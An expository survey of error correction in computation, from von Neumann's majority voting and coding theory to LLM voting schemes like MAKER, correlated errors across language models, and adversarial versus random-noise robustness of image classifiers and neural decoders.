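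A machine that uses only short wires needs another way to correct errors. Gács considered a row of cells that each store a digit and repeatedly take a majority vote with their two neighbours. A single wrong cell recovers, but two adjacent wrong cells outvote the correct neighbour on either side and stay wrong for ever. Toom had found that voting works on a two-dimensional grid if each cell votes with its northern and eastern neighbours. Gács also built a reliable one-dimensional machine, using a complicated hierarchy of cells that continually repairs its own organisation. Both his model and von Neumann's cover only temporary failures, after which a part works normally again.

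### Codes in place of copies

A bundle is a repetition code, which is an inefficient way to communicate. In their 1963 book *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, Winograd and Cowan tried to use better codes for computation. They spread several calculations over a block of modules, much as a parity digit depends on several message digits. With large enough blocks, they could make errors as rare as desired while keeping the number of modules per calculation fixed, which corresponds to Shannon's positive rate.

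However, each module has to compute a more complicated function of more inputs, and the result assumes that complicated modules fail no more often than simple ones. If a module's failure rate grows with the number of parts inside it, larger blocks also cause more errors, and the advantage may disappear.

With repetition, performing any operation line by line on two bundles that carry correct digits gives a bundle that also carries a correct digit. Other codes lack this property. In the code that keeps the number of 1s even, for example, 110 and 011 are valid, but combining them digit by digit with AND gives 010, which is not. A machine using such a code has to rebuild it with faulty gates as it computes.

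A memory avoids this difficulty because it only has to keep its codewords unchanged. Gács reports that in 1968 Taylor used low-density parity-check codes to design a memory for K bits in which the number of unreliable parts grows only in proportion to K. Von Neumann's method needs on the order of n log n unreliable parts to replace n perfect ones. Gács cites a proof that the extra logarithmic factor is in some sense the best possible.

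### Neural networks with internal noise

Von Neumann's organs carry only 0s and 1s, but neural network units carry continuous values, which noise can shift slightly as well as reverse. Some recent work adapts error correction to these values.

#### Grid codes

*Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) distinguishes ordinary error correction, in which the gates that repair errors are perfect, from fault tolerance, in which those gates are faulty too. It considers failing connections and Gaussian noise in neural activity. It protects continuous values with a code taken from grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when an animal reaches regularly spaced positions.

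A group of grid cells indicates where the animal is within a repeating interval, but not which repetition it is in. Several groups with different intervals together determine the position. An example with whole numbers shows how this can correct errors. With intervals of 3, 5, 7 and 11, the number 8 has remainders 2, 3, 1 and 8. Two different numbers from 0 to 14 never share more than one of these remainders. If noise changes one remainder of 8, the number 8 still matches the other three, and any other number in the range matches at most two of the four.

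The resulting network stores values in this code and corrects them with noisy neurons as it computes. As in von Neumann's constructions, it can reach any desired reliability if each neuron's fault rate stays below a threshold. The overhead consists of the extra groups of cells and the neurons that decode and restore them. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* also treats a faulty wire as a fault in the gate it feeds. This simplifies the analysis but doesn't address Gács's objection that a long wire may fail most of the time.

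#### Parity checks on the weights

Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, protect ordinary trained networks against corrupted weights and errors in calculation. A layer with weights H and input x should produce Hx. Their fault model is

y = (H + E)x + e

where E contains a few large errors in the stored weights and e contains errors that arise during the calculation.

Lu and colleagues' method works like a parity digit for real numbers. After training, they adjust the weights slightly so that the last row of a layer's weight matrix H equals minus the sum of the other rows, which makes the layer's outputs add up to zero for any input. Outputs of 3, −1 and −2 pass this check, but if the last becomes −1.5, the sum is 0.5 and the check fails. They also make the weights satisfy hundreds of random linear equations. When a check fails, a linear program finds the correction that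 restores all the equations with the smallest total change to the weights. If few weights are wrong, this usually identifies the true errors.

The tests covered one layer in each of two image classifiers. The first layer of a small network for handwritten digits has 200,704 weights. With up to 210 of them (about 0.1%) corrupted, accuracy after correction stayed almost as high as without faults. The other network, which classifies small colour photographs, was 93.18% accurate without protection or faults. Its output layer has 5,120 weights, and with correction the network's accuracy remained stable when up to 210 of them (about 4%) were corrupted.

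As Lu and colleagues say, the method adds no parameters, but it does add redundancy. The equations remove about 14% of the weights' degrees of freedom in the first network's protected layer and about 20% in the second's. The networks evidently did not need all of them. The main drawback arises when an error occurs, because solving a linear program takes much more computation than decoding an ordinary binary code.

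The method is also not fault-tolerant in von Neumann's sense, because the linear program has to run correctly. To find e, the computer recalculates the layer's output with the stored weights and compares the result with y. This works only if the second calculation is free of errors, in which case the computer could simply use the output it calculates with the repaired weights. The calculation errors in the tests were also much smaller than the weight errors, with a standard deviation of 0.01 compared with 2. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that the method can repair memory, but little evidence about how it handles unreliable arithmetic.

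#### Limits for a noisy receiver

Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*, look for limits that apply to any design. A sensor sends data over a noisy line to a receiver, which has to estimate something from it. The receiver may use m noisy operations per estimate, and each operation acts as a small noisy channel. If the line is available n times per estimate, the information R that the task requires must satisfy

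R ≤ min(nC_line, mC_gate)

where C_line and C_gate are the capacities of the line and of one operation.

For example, 100 uses of Shannon's line with a 1% error rate can deliver up to 92 bits. If the receiver has only 60 operations with the same error rate, at most 55 bits can pass through them, so a task that needs 70 bits is impossible even with a better line.

Dividing the receiver's work into stages can lower this limit. Suppose the receiver first decodes the message with 30 operations, discards the original signal, and then uses the other 30 to make its estimate. All the information must pass through both groups, so the limit halves to about 28 bits. If the second stage still has access to the original signal, the limit returns to 55 bits. Liu and colleagues stress that the loss isn't a general consequence of noisy computation.

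These limits establish what is impossible, but not how to build a working receiver. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.3 bits, for which the formula gives a minimum of only four operations at a 1% error rate. A real classifier needs vastly more because it has to compute the class as well as pass it on. Liu and colleagues show that some designs can approach the limits if the decoding and control circuits are reliable. When every gate in the receiver is noisy, they give only a conservative upper limit that depends on the circuit's depth, and the best achievable performance is unknown.

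### A million steps by majority vote

Language models have a problem much like von Neumann's. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will almost certainly fail somewhere in a million-step task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by voting among several model answers at every step.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position.

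MAKER asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the correct answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes would solve the whole puzzle about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would solve it about 99.9% of the time. With p = 90%, a lead of eight would succeed about 98% of the time. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as does the size of von Neumann's bundles.

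Voting after each step is important because two responses containing many moves would rarely match exactly, and the cost of the calls would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. Voting on single moves also acts as a restoring step, since each new call starts from a position that has already won a vote.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes to choose each move. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only three votes, but one took 18 rounds.

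MAKER has a large advantage over von Neumann's machine because ordinary software counts the votes and passes on the result almost perfectly. The limit of 1/6 therefore doesn't apply, and the method can work for any p above 50%. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, since every step is small, two answers are easy to compare, and a short computer program could solve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a known plan, not whether they can find one.

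*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER with iterative decoding, in which repeated local checks gradually remove errors from a long code. It calls the similarity structural because its theory covers only missing answers, not wrong ones. It also excludes general debate between models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### When models make the same mistakes

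All these calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of questions. Now suppose that all three give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions, and the rest of their errors are independent. The vote is then wrong on about 5.8%, and adding more models that share these errors cannot bring the error rate below 5%.

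Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, MAKER's rule picks the right answer 23% of the time when it requires a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten.

#### Repeated answers from one model

Meyerson and colleagues first checked for shared errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step went wrong both times. But if the model makes about one error per 1,000 steps, the first run had only about ten errors, so this test could detect only a strong tendency to repeat mistakes.

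In the full run, some errors recurred across votes on the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong in at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when MAKER accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed many of the double errors, but a few steps still had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which would serve the same purpose as von Neumann's shuffling.

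#### Answers from different models

Using different language models does not ensure that their errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

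Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to improve on the best models by combining them.

Some of the agreement may have causes other than shared flaws in the models. One wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, so even independent models would agree more often than random guessers. The official answer may also be wrong, and then two good models that are both right will seem to share an error. This could explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models.

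Voting also depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question, not only on how often they then give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. It samples several answers from each model and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, the measure is the share in which both are wrong in the same way. Suppose each model answers a question five times. The first gives a wrong answer three times, the second gives the same wrong answer twice, and all their other answers are correct. Of the 25 pairs, 19 contain a wrong answer and 6 of those contain the same wrong answer twice, so the measure is 6/19, or about 0.32.

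Checking whether a model repeats its answer doesn't reliably reveal shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each tended to keep giving it when asked again. The sample is small, and not all of the comparisons were statistically significant.

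*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures how shared errors affect majority voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer but that no vote can recover it. This probably overstates what the group knows, since one of 15 models may pick the right option by luck.

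The legal questions and the Towers of Hanoi involve different kinds of error. On the puzzle, the model nearly always found the right move, and another attempt usually corrected an occasional slip. A model that has learned a legal rule wrongly will keep making the same mistake, and other models trained on similar text may have learned it too.

Using one model to check another has the same problem, because the checker is also unreliable. Kim and colleagues used strong models in place of the official answers to grade other models. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was especially large for models from the grader's own company.

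## Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Majority votes and long codes work because random faults rarely hit all the wrong places at once, but an attacker can choose faults that do. Calling a code or a network robust can therefore mean either that its error rate stays low under random noise or that its answer stays correct under every perturbation up to a given size. The same system can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

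### Codes against an attacker

If 10% of the digits on a binary line are flipped at random, the capacity is 0.53 bits per digit. Suppose instead that an attacker sees the whole codeword and chooses which 10% to flip, and the receiver must recover the message every time.

If two codewords of 1,000 digits differ in 200 places, the attacker can flip 100 of those 200 digits to produce a block exactly halfway between them, and the receiver can't tell which one the sender chose. To prevent this, every pair of codewords must differ in more than 20% of their places. Random noise flips only about 20 of the 200 digits on average, and the chance that it flips 100 or more is less than 1 in 10^45. A code for random noise can safely include some pairs this close, so it has room for more codewords.

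A simple procedure shows that a rate of 0.28 is possible against the attacker. One can choose codewords one at a time, and after each choice cross out every block that differs from it in 20% of places or fewer. Each choice crosses out about 2^(0.72n) of the 2^n possible blocks, so there is room for at least 2^(0.28n) codewords.

Nobody knows the best possible rate. The lowest proven upper limit was 0.4614 from 1977 until 2026, when Alrabiah and Guruswami's *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* lowered it to about 0.4609. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced similar improvements at about the same time. Alrabiah and Guruswami use random noise to study the attacker. They look for a low-capacity random channel over which a receiver still has a fair chance of decoding any code with the required minimum distance. Shannon's converse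 then limits the rate of all such codes to that channel's capacity.

| Digits flipped | Capacity with random flips | Rate known to be possible with chosen flips | Upper limit with chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 15% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The rate against an attacker falls to zero at 25% because every pair of codewords must then differ in more than half of their places, and only a few codewords can all be that far apart. With M codewords, the share of pairs that differ in any one place is at most M/(2(M − 1)), reached when half the codewords have a 0 there and half have a 1. This is barely more than half when M is large. If every pair must differ in 51% of places, the code can have at most 51 codewords, however long the blocks are. That is less than 6 bits per block, so the rate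 approaches zero as the blocks get longer.

The attacker's advantage depends partly on whether the receiver must identify a single message. Alrabiah and Guruswami point out that if a short list of candidate messages is enough, codes can reach any rate below the random-noise capacity even when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. At 10% flips, the limit returns to 0.53, the same as for random noise.

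Capacity also depends on what the attacker knows. *Beating the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Online Channels* (2011) considers an attacker who must decide whether to corrupt each digit before seeing the later ones. The effect is easiest to calculate for erasures, where the receiver knows which digits are missing. If 10% of digits are erased at random, the capacity is 0.9. According to *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (2014), an attacker who chooses which 10% to erase as the digits pass reduces it to 0.8. An attacker who sees the whole codeword in advance reduces it to 0.69 or less.

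Limited computing power weakens an attacker too. *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2026) discusses codes in which the sender and receiver share a public random seed. Against an attacker with limited computing power, these codes can beat the bounds that hold for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

An image classifier often works under the hardest of these conditions. The attacker sees the whole image before changing it and may have a copy of the network, and the classifier usually has to give a single answer.

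### Why random noise mostly misses

As the rate approaches zero, codes can tolerate almost 50% random flips but only 25% chosen ones, a factor of two. The factor is far larger for a network. The simplest case is a linear classifier that multiplies each of the d values in an image x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and gets a score:

f(x) = w·x + b

It labels the image "tulip" if the score is positive and "rose" if the score is negative. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where the score is zero. An image's distance from this boundary is r = |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

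1. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. For a given length, the most harmful perturbation of a tulip points directly against w. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation only slightly longer than r.
2. A random perturbation has some length t and a random direction. Only its component along w changes the score.
3. A direction in d dimensions has d components whose squares add up to 1. Since no direction is favoured, the squared component along w averages 1/d.
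4. A random perturbation of length t therefore typically moves the image only t/√d towards or away from the boundary. To cross it, t has to be about r√d.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. Random noise must therefore be about 388 times as long as the attacker's perturbation to have the same effect.

Random noise does less harm than a worst-case perturbation of the same size because random changes mostly cancel. Suppose all the weights have the same size, and an attacker shifts each of the 150,528 values by one brightness level in the harmful direction. The total effect is 150,528 times that of a single change. If each value instead moves up or down by one level at random, the total is typically only about 388 times that of a single change.

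The factor of 388 describes typical noise, but the chance of crossing the boundary rises gradually with the noise's length. Noise 388 times as long as the attacker's perturbation crosses it about 16% of the time, and noise 167 times as long still crosses it 1% of the time.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to worst-case perturbations for linear and quadratic classifiers. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other random disturbances, such as rounding errors and noise that affects only a few pixels.

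#### Curved boundaries

A neural network's boundary is curved, so the calculation applies only if the boundary is nearly flat over the distance that random noise covers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat it has to be. They measured curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, from either side, at its tightest spot. A smaller radius means the boundary bends more sharply.

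For purely random noise on a 224-pixel image, the theorem requires this ball's radius to be at least about 750,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. The requirement is this large because noise has to move the image 388 times that distance to reach the boundary, mostly parallel to it, and even a gentle curve in the boundary would matter over that range. If the condition holds, the factor is again about √d.

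Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can perturb the input only along m randomly chosen directions and their combinations. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's, where d is the number of input dimensions. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. Such an attacker can therefore still cause errors with a perturbation that may be too faint to see.

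They checked this prediction on three network designs, using 1,000 images for each test. When they restricted the attacker to 1/100 of the dimensions, the average length of the perturbation was within 10% of the prediction. The evidence is weaker for purely random noise. Apart from one illustrated example, they didn't test perturbations confined to a single random direction. They also estimated the boundary's curvature from two-dimensional slices. It was low enough for the prediction to apply to attacks restricted to 1/1,000 of the dimensions, but the curvature limit for purely random noise is about 150 times stricter.

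### What errors in noise reveal

Fawzi and colleagues showed that a network can withstand a lot of random noise even when a boundary is very close. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue that if a network makes even a few errors in random noise, a boundary is probably very close.

Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each value of an image, and a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

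−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a bell-shaped variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

This distance doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the length of the noise, about σ√d, grows with it. The noise has a length of 5.5 on an image from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, which has 3,072 values, and 39 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker's perturbation is therefore about 24 times shorter than the noise on the small image and 167 times shorter on the larger one. Spread evenly over the larger image, it would change each value by about 0.15 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

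Reducing the error rate in noise moves the nearest error away very slowly:

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

For the nearest error to be at a distance of 1, the classifier could misclassify only about one in 10^23 noisy copies. No test with random noise could confirm such a low rate, so a network may pass every practical noise test and still have errors nearby.

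#### Tests on real networks

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the linear classifier. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the allowed size.

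For most images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the formula predicted. The biggest exceptions came from a network with adversarial training, or training on images altered by an attack. Its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

One photograph of a panda illustrates both the value and the limits of the prediction. With noise of 0.08, a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong answer, it found an error at only 0.024, across a different boundary from the one revealed by the errors in noise. The network classified that image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

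#### Noisy images and clean images

Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to every classifier. It implies that, for a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy image as far as possible from an error. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy images at a noise level of 0.1, at least half of all noisy images must be within 0.23 of an error.

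The theorem doesn't guarantee that the clean image is close to an error. A classifier could be right about every image within 38.96 of a clean photograph and wrong about everything farther away. Almost all noisy copies are about 38.8 from the photograph, and about 1% are beyond 38.96 and so misclassified. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 0.16 from an error, while the clean photograph is 38.96 from one. Real networks don't seem to behave like this, but only experiments can establish that.

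Ford and colleagues found an exception to their pattern in a network for handwritten digits, which adversarial training had made more robust to small perturbations but no better at handling noise. Their results are strong evidence that the two kinds of robustness usually went together in the image networks of the time, but they don't prove that one always implies the other.

#### Measuring the worst case

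Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation they tried within a stated size. An attack can miss errors, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower. Calculating the true value exactly is impractical for large networks. By 2019, researchers had published hundreds of defences, but Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose reported robustness an independent group had confirmed.

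Many of the failed defences hid the gradients that attacks use to choose their steps, without moving the errors farther away. Testing with noise can expose this problem because it doesn't need gradients. None of the failed defences that Ford and colleagues tested made a network more accurate in Gaussian noise. A lack of improvement in noise is a useful warning sign, although the network for handwritten digits would have failed the same check even though it really was more robust to small perturbations.

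Some disturbances, such as contrast changes and JPEG compression, are neither random nor chosen to fool the network. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on images with random noise, but its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast fell from about 86% to 55%. Another network, trained with Gaussian noise, was 57% accurate on very noisy photographs. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the same kind of photographs were compressed as JPEG files, though people can hardly see the difference.

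### Neural networks as channel decoders

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, tested both kinds of robustness on error-correcting codes. They studied ECCT and CrossMPT, two neural networks that decode messages sent over a line with Gaussian noise and use the transformer design behind most language models. They compared these with min-sum and sum-product, two standard decoders that repeatedly pass estimates between the digits and the parity checks.

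The researchers added a small perturbation to the noisy signal before decoding. They either drew it at random or used projected gradient descent to choose one that would make ECCT fail. They gave the same perturbed signals to all four decoders. The table shows how often decoding failed for a code with 60 message digits in a block of 121, at the lowest noise level in the study.

| Decoder | No extra perturbation | Random perturbation | Perturbation chosen against ECCT |
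|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 17 |
| CrossMPT | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 55 |
| Min-sum | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The chosen perturbation made ECCT fail about 650 times as often. It also worked against CrossMPT, so the two networks seem to share weaknesses. It had little effect on the standard decoders. The networks' greater sensitivity didn't come with much greater accuracy on this code. Without any extra perturbation, ECCT did slightly worse than sum-product, and CrossMPT did only slightly better.

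Lei and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that would harm as many signals as possible. Such a fixed perturbation is distortion rather than noise by Shannon's definitions, so a receiver that had a copy of it could subtract it. Constant interference or a hardware fault could produce something similar without an attacker. On a code with blocks of 49 digits, the perturbation raised CrossMPT's failure rate from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 340, while random perturbations of the same size raised it to 1 in 9,800.

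The size of these perturbations is uncertain because Lei and colleagues describe the limit both as a thousandth of the signal's length and as a thousandth of its energy. Energy grows with the square of length, so the second description allows a perturbation 3.2% as long as the signal. Even at the larger size, random perturbations would add only about 0.5% to the power of the channel noise. That should make ECCT fail roughly a tenth more often, so neither limit easily explains why its failure rate tripled.

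The comparison also favors the standard decoders, because Lei and colleagues designed perturbations only against the networks. If the limit on a perturbation's size was 3.2% of the signal's length, the isoperimetric inequality implies that the best possible attack would make sum-product fail at least once in about 900 messages, whatever the shape of the decoder's boundaries. The perturbation designed against ECCT made sum-product fail only once in 10,000 messages.

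## Error-correcting codes inside classifiers

In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri proposed giving each class a codeword to correct the errors that classifiers make when they learn from limited data. Their method has three steps:

1. Write a table of binary codewords, one row for each class. Each column then divides the classes into two groups.
2. For each column, train a binary classifier to decide which group an input belongs to.
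3. For a new input, join the binary answers into a string and choose the class with the nearest codeword.

Dietterich and Bakiri gave each of the ten handwritten digits a 15-bit codeword. The first bit separates even digits from odd ones, and the second separates 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9 from the rest. Any two codewords differ in at least seven bits, so the classifier can get up to three bits wrong and still choose the right digit.

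An ordinary classifier with one unit per class also has a codeword for each class, with a 1 in that class's place and 0s elsewhere. Two such codewords differ in only two places, which is too few to correct any error.

### A 16-bit code

Repeated doubling, starting from the single codeword 0, produces a Hadamard code, whose codewords are far apart. Each doubling turns every codeword into two longer ones, the codeword followed by itself and the codeword followed by its opposite, with 0s and 1s swapped. The first doubling gives 00 and 01, and the second gives 0000, 0011, 0101 and 0110. After four doublings there are 16 codewords of 16 bits, and any two differ in exactly eight places. A ten-class problem can use any ten of them, and no set of ten 16-bit codewords can have every pair differ in more than eight places.

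A minimum distance of 8 lets the classifier correct three wrong bits. Suppose each bit is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of four or more wrong bits is

1 − Σ (16 choose k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(16−k) ≈ 0.007,

where k runs from 0 to 3. Decoding therefore fails about 0.7% of the time, or slightly less if some patterns of four errors happen to be correctable.

If the bits always fail together, decoding fails 5% of the time and the code is useless. Errors in groups of four can be even worse, because sixteen bits with a 5% error rate produce an average of 0.8 errors per image, enough to put four errors in 20% of the images.

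Dietterich and Bakiri kept the columns of the table well apart, as well as the rows, because two identical columns would lead to identical mistakes. Two opposite columns would do the same, since the learning algorithms treat the two groups symmetrically. All the binary classifiers still learn from the same examples, and Dietterich and Bakiri said the key open problem was to explain why their errors were fairly independent.

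The errors were evidently independent enough for the code to help. In predicting how English letters are pronounced, neural networks with an error-correcting code were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.9% for networks with one unit per class. Dietterich and Bakiri tested neural networks on five tasks, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. With decision trees, the code did significantly better than the standard method in six of eight tasks. In letter recognition, the code helped neural networks most when there were few training examples, and with 16,000 examples one unit per class did very slightly better.

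### Output codes as a defence against attacks

Verma and Swami applied the method to adversarial perturbations in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They noted that adversarial attacks, unlike the noise in coding theory, are not random, but argued that the comparison was still useful.

Their networks used Hadamard codes with 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. To score a class, the decoder multiplies each output by the corresponding entry of the class's codeword and adds the results. If all 16 outputs are correct, the right class scores 16 and every other class scores 0. If one output is reversed, the right class scores 14 and the others score 2 or −2. The decoder then divides each positive score by the sum of the positive scores to get a probability. An attacker has to change several outputs at once to change the answer, and a partly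 successful attack lowers the network's confidence.

Verma and Swami also divided the bits among four networks with no shared parameters. They tested this design on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, attacking it using projected gradient descent with full access to the networks. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 in the digits and 0.031 in the photographs. They compared the design with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

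| Network | Minimum distance | Accuracy on attacked digits | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 2 | 8.2% | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| One unit per class, two separate networks | 2 | 38.2% | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 8 | 42.1% | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| 16-bit code, four separate networks | 8 | 92.9% | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, four separate networks | 16 | 89.8% | 89.1% | 57.4% |
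| Adversarial training | 2 | 92.5% | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The 16-bit version with four networks appeared to match or beat adversarial training on both datasets, without training on attacked images. For the photographs, it had about a twentieth as many parameters as the adversarially trained model. A 64-bit code reached 60.1% accuracy on the attacked photographs.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen recently published defences, including Verma and Swami's, using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The accuracies under attack in the table were therefore high because the original attacks were too weak, not because harmful perturbations were rare. The figures for clean photographs are unaffected.

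Verma and Swami's own results gave reason to doubt their defence. Random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on photographs by 4.9 percentage points and that of the four-network 16-bit version by 4.6. The code seemed to make the network seven times as accurate under attack but hardly changed its resistance to noise. Ford and colleagues had found the same mismatch in other failed defences. This reason for doubt was weaker for the 32-bit code, which lost only 2.2 points to noise, though adversarial training lost even less, at 1.5.

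Verma and Swami checked whether their networks merely hid the gradients that attacks follow. They concluded that the robustness was genuine because accuracy fell to nearly zero when they allowed larger perturbations. But this only shows that the attack works when perturbations are large enough, and it may still miss much smaller ones that would also cause an error.

### Why distant codewords don't protect the input

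An attacker changes the image, but the code's distance is between outputs. Two almost identical images can produce codewords that differ in eight places.

Each bit has its own boundary in the space of possible images, where its value changes from 0 to 1. Suppose these boundaries are flat and an image is at the same distance r from all of them. With a 16-bit Hadamard code, the attacker must cross at least four boundaries to bring the output as close to a wrong codeword as to the right one.

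If the four binary classifiers rely on the same features, their boundaries are parallel, and a perturbation of length r crosses all four. If the boundaries are at right angles, the attacker needs a perturbation of length r√4, which is only twice as long, although the same independence would reduce a 5% rate of random errors to 0.7%. A 32-bit code would require crossing at least eight boundaries, which increases the length to only 2.8r. Boundaries that face in conflicting directions would be harder to cross together, but spacing out the codewords does not create them.

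A code could even reduce r. Each bit separates somewhat arbitrary groups of classes, such as 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9 from the other digits. The boundary between such groups may be more complicated than the boundary around one class, so it may pass closer to the image.

Verma and Swami answered part of this objection. They reported that the outputs of coded and ordinary networks were about equally sensitive to small changes in the image. If so, a larger change in the outputs should require a larger change in the image. However, this argument uses a linear approximation, which is only reliable close to the original image. A network's outputs may change much faster a short distance away.

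### Separate and diverse networks

One response is to make the bits depend less on shared features. Verma and Swami noted that correlated errors reduce the effective distance between codewords, so they used separate networks. Dividing the 16 bits among four networks raised accuracy on attacked photographs from 9.9% to 51.5%, but because of the adaptive attack, this gain isn't reliable evidence of robustness. The four bits within each network still depend on one another, and if one network gets all four wrong, that is more errors than the code is guaranteed to correct.

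In *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, Song, Kang and Tay (2019) gave every bit of the code its own feature-extracting network. They chose the code so that the way one bit groups the classes reveals as little as possible about the way another does. They trained all the networks together, with an extra loss term intended to make each network's features useless for predicting the other bits.

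It's unclear how well this extra term serves its purpose. In the final design, all the networks share the same last step. The term only rewards each network for giving uncertain answers, and two uncertain networks can still fail on the same images.

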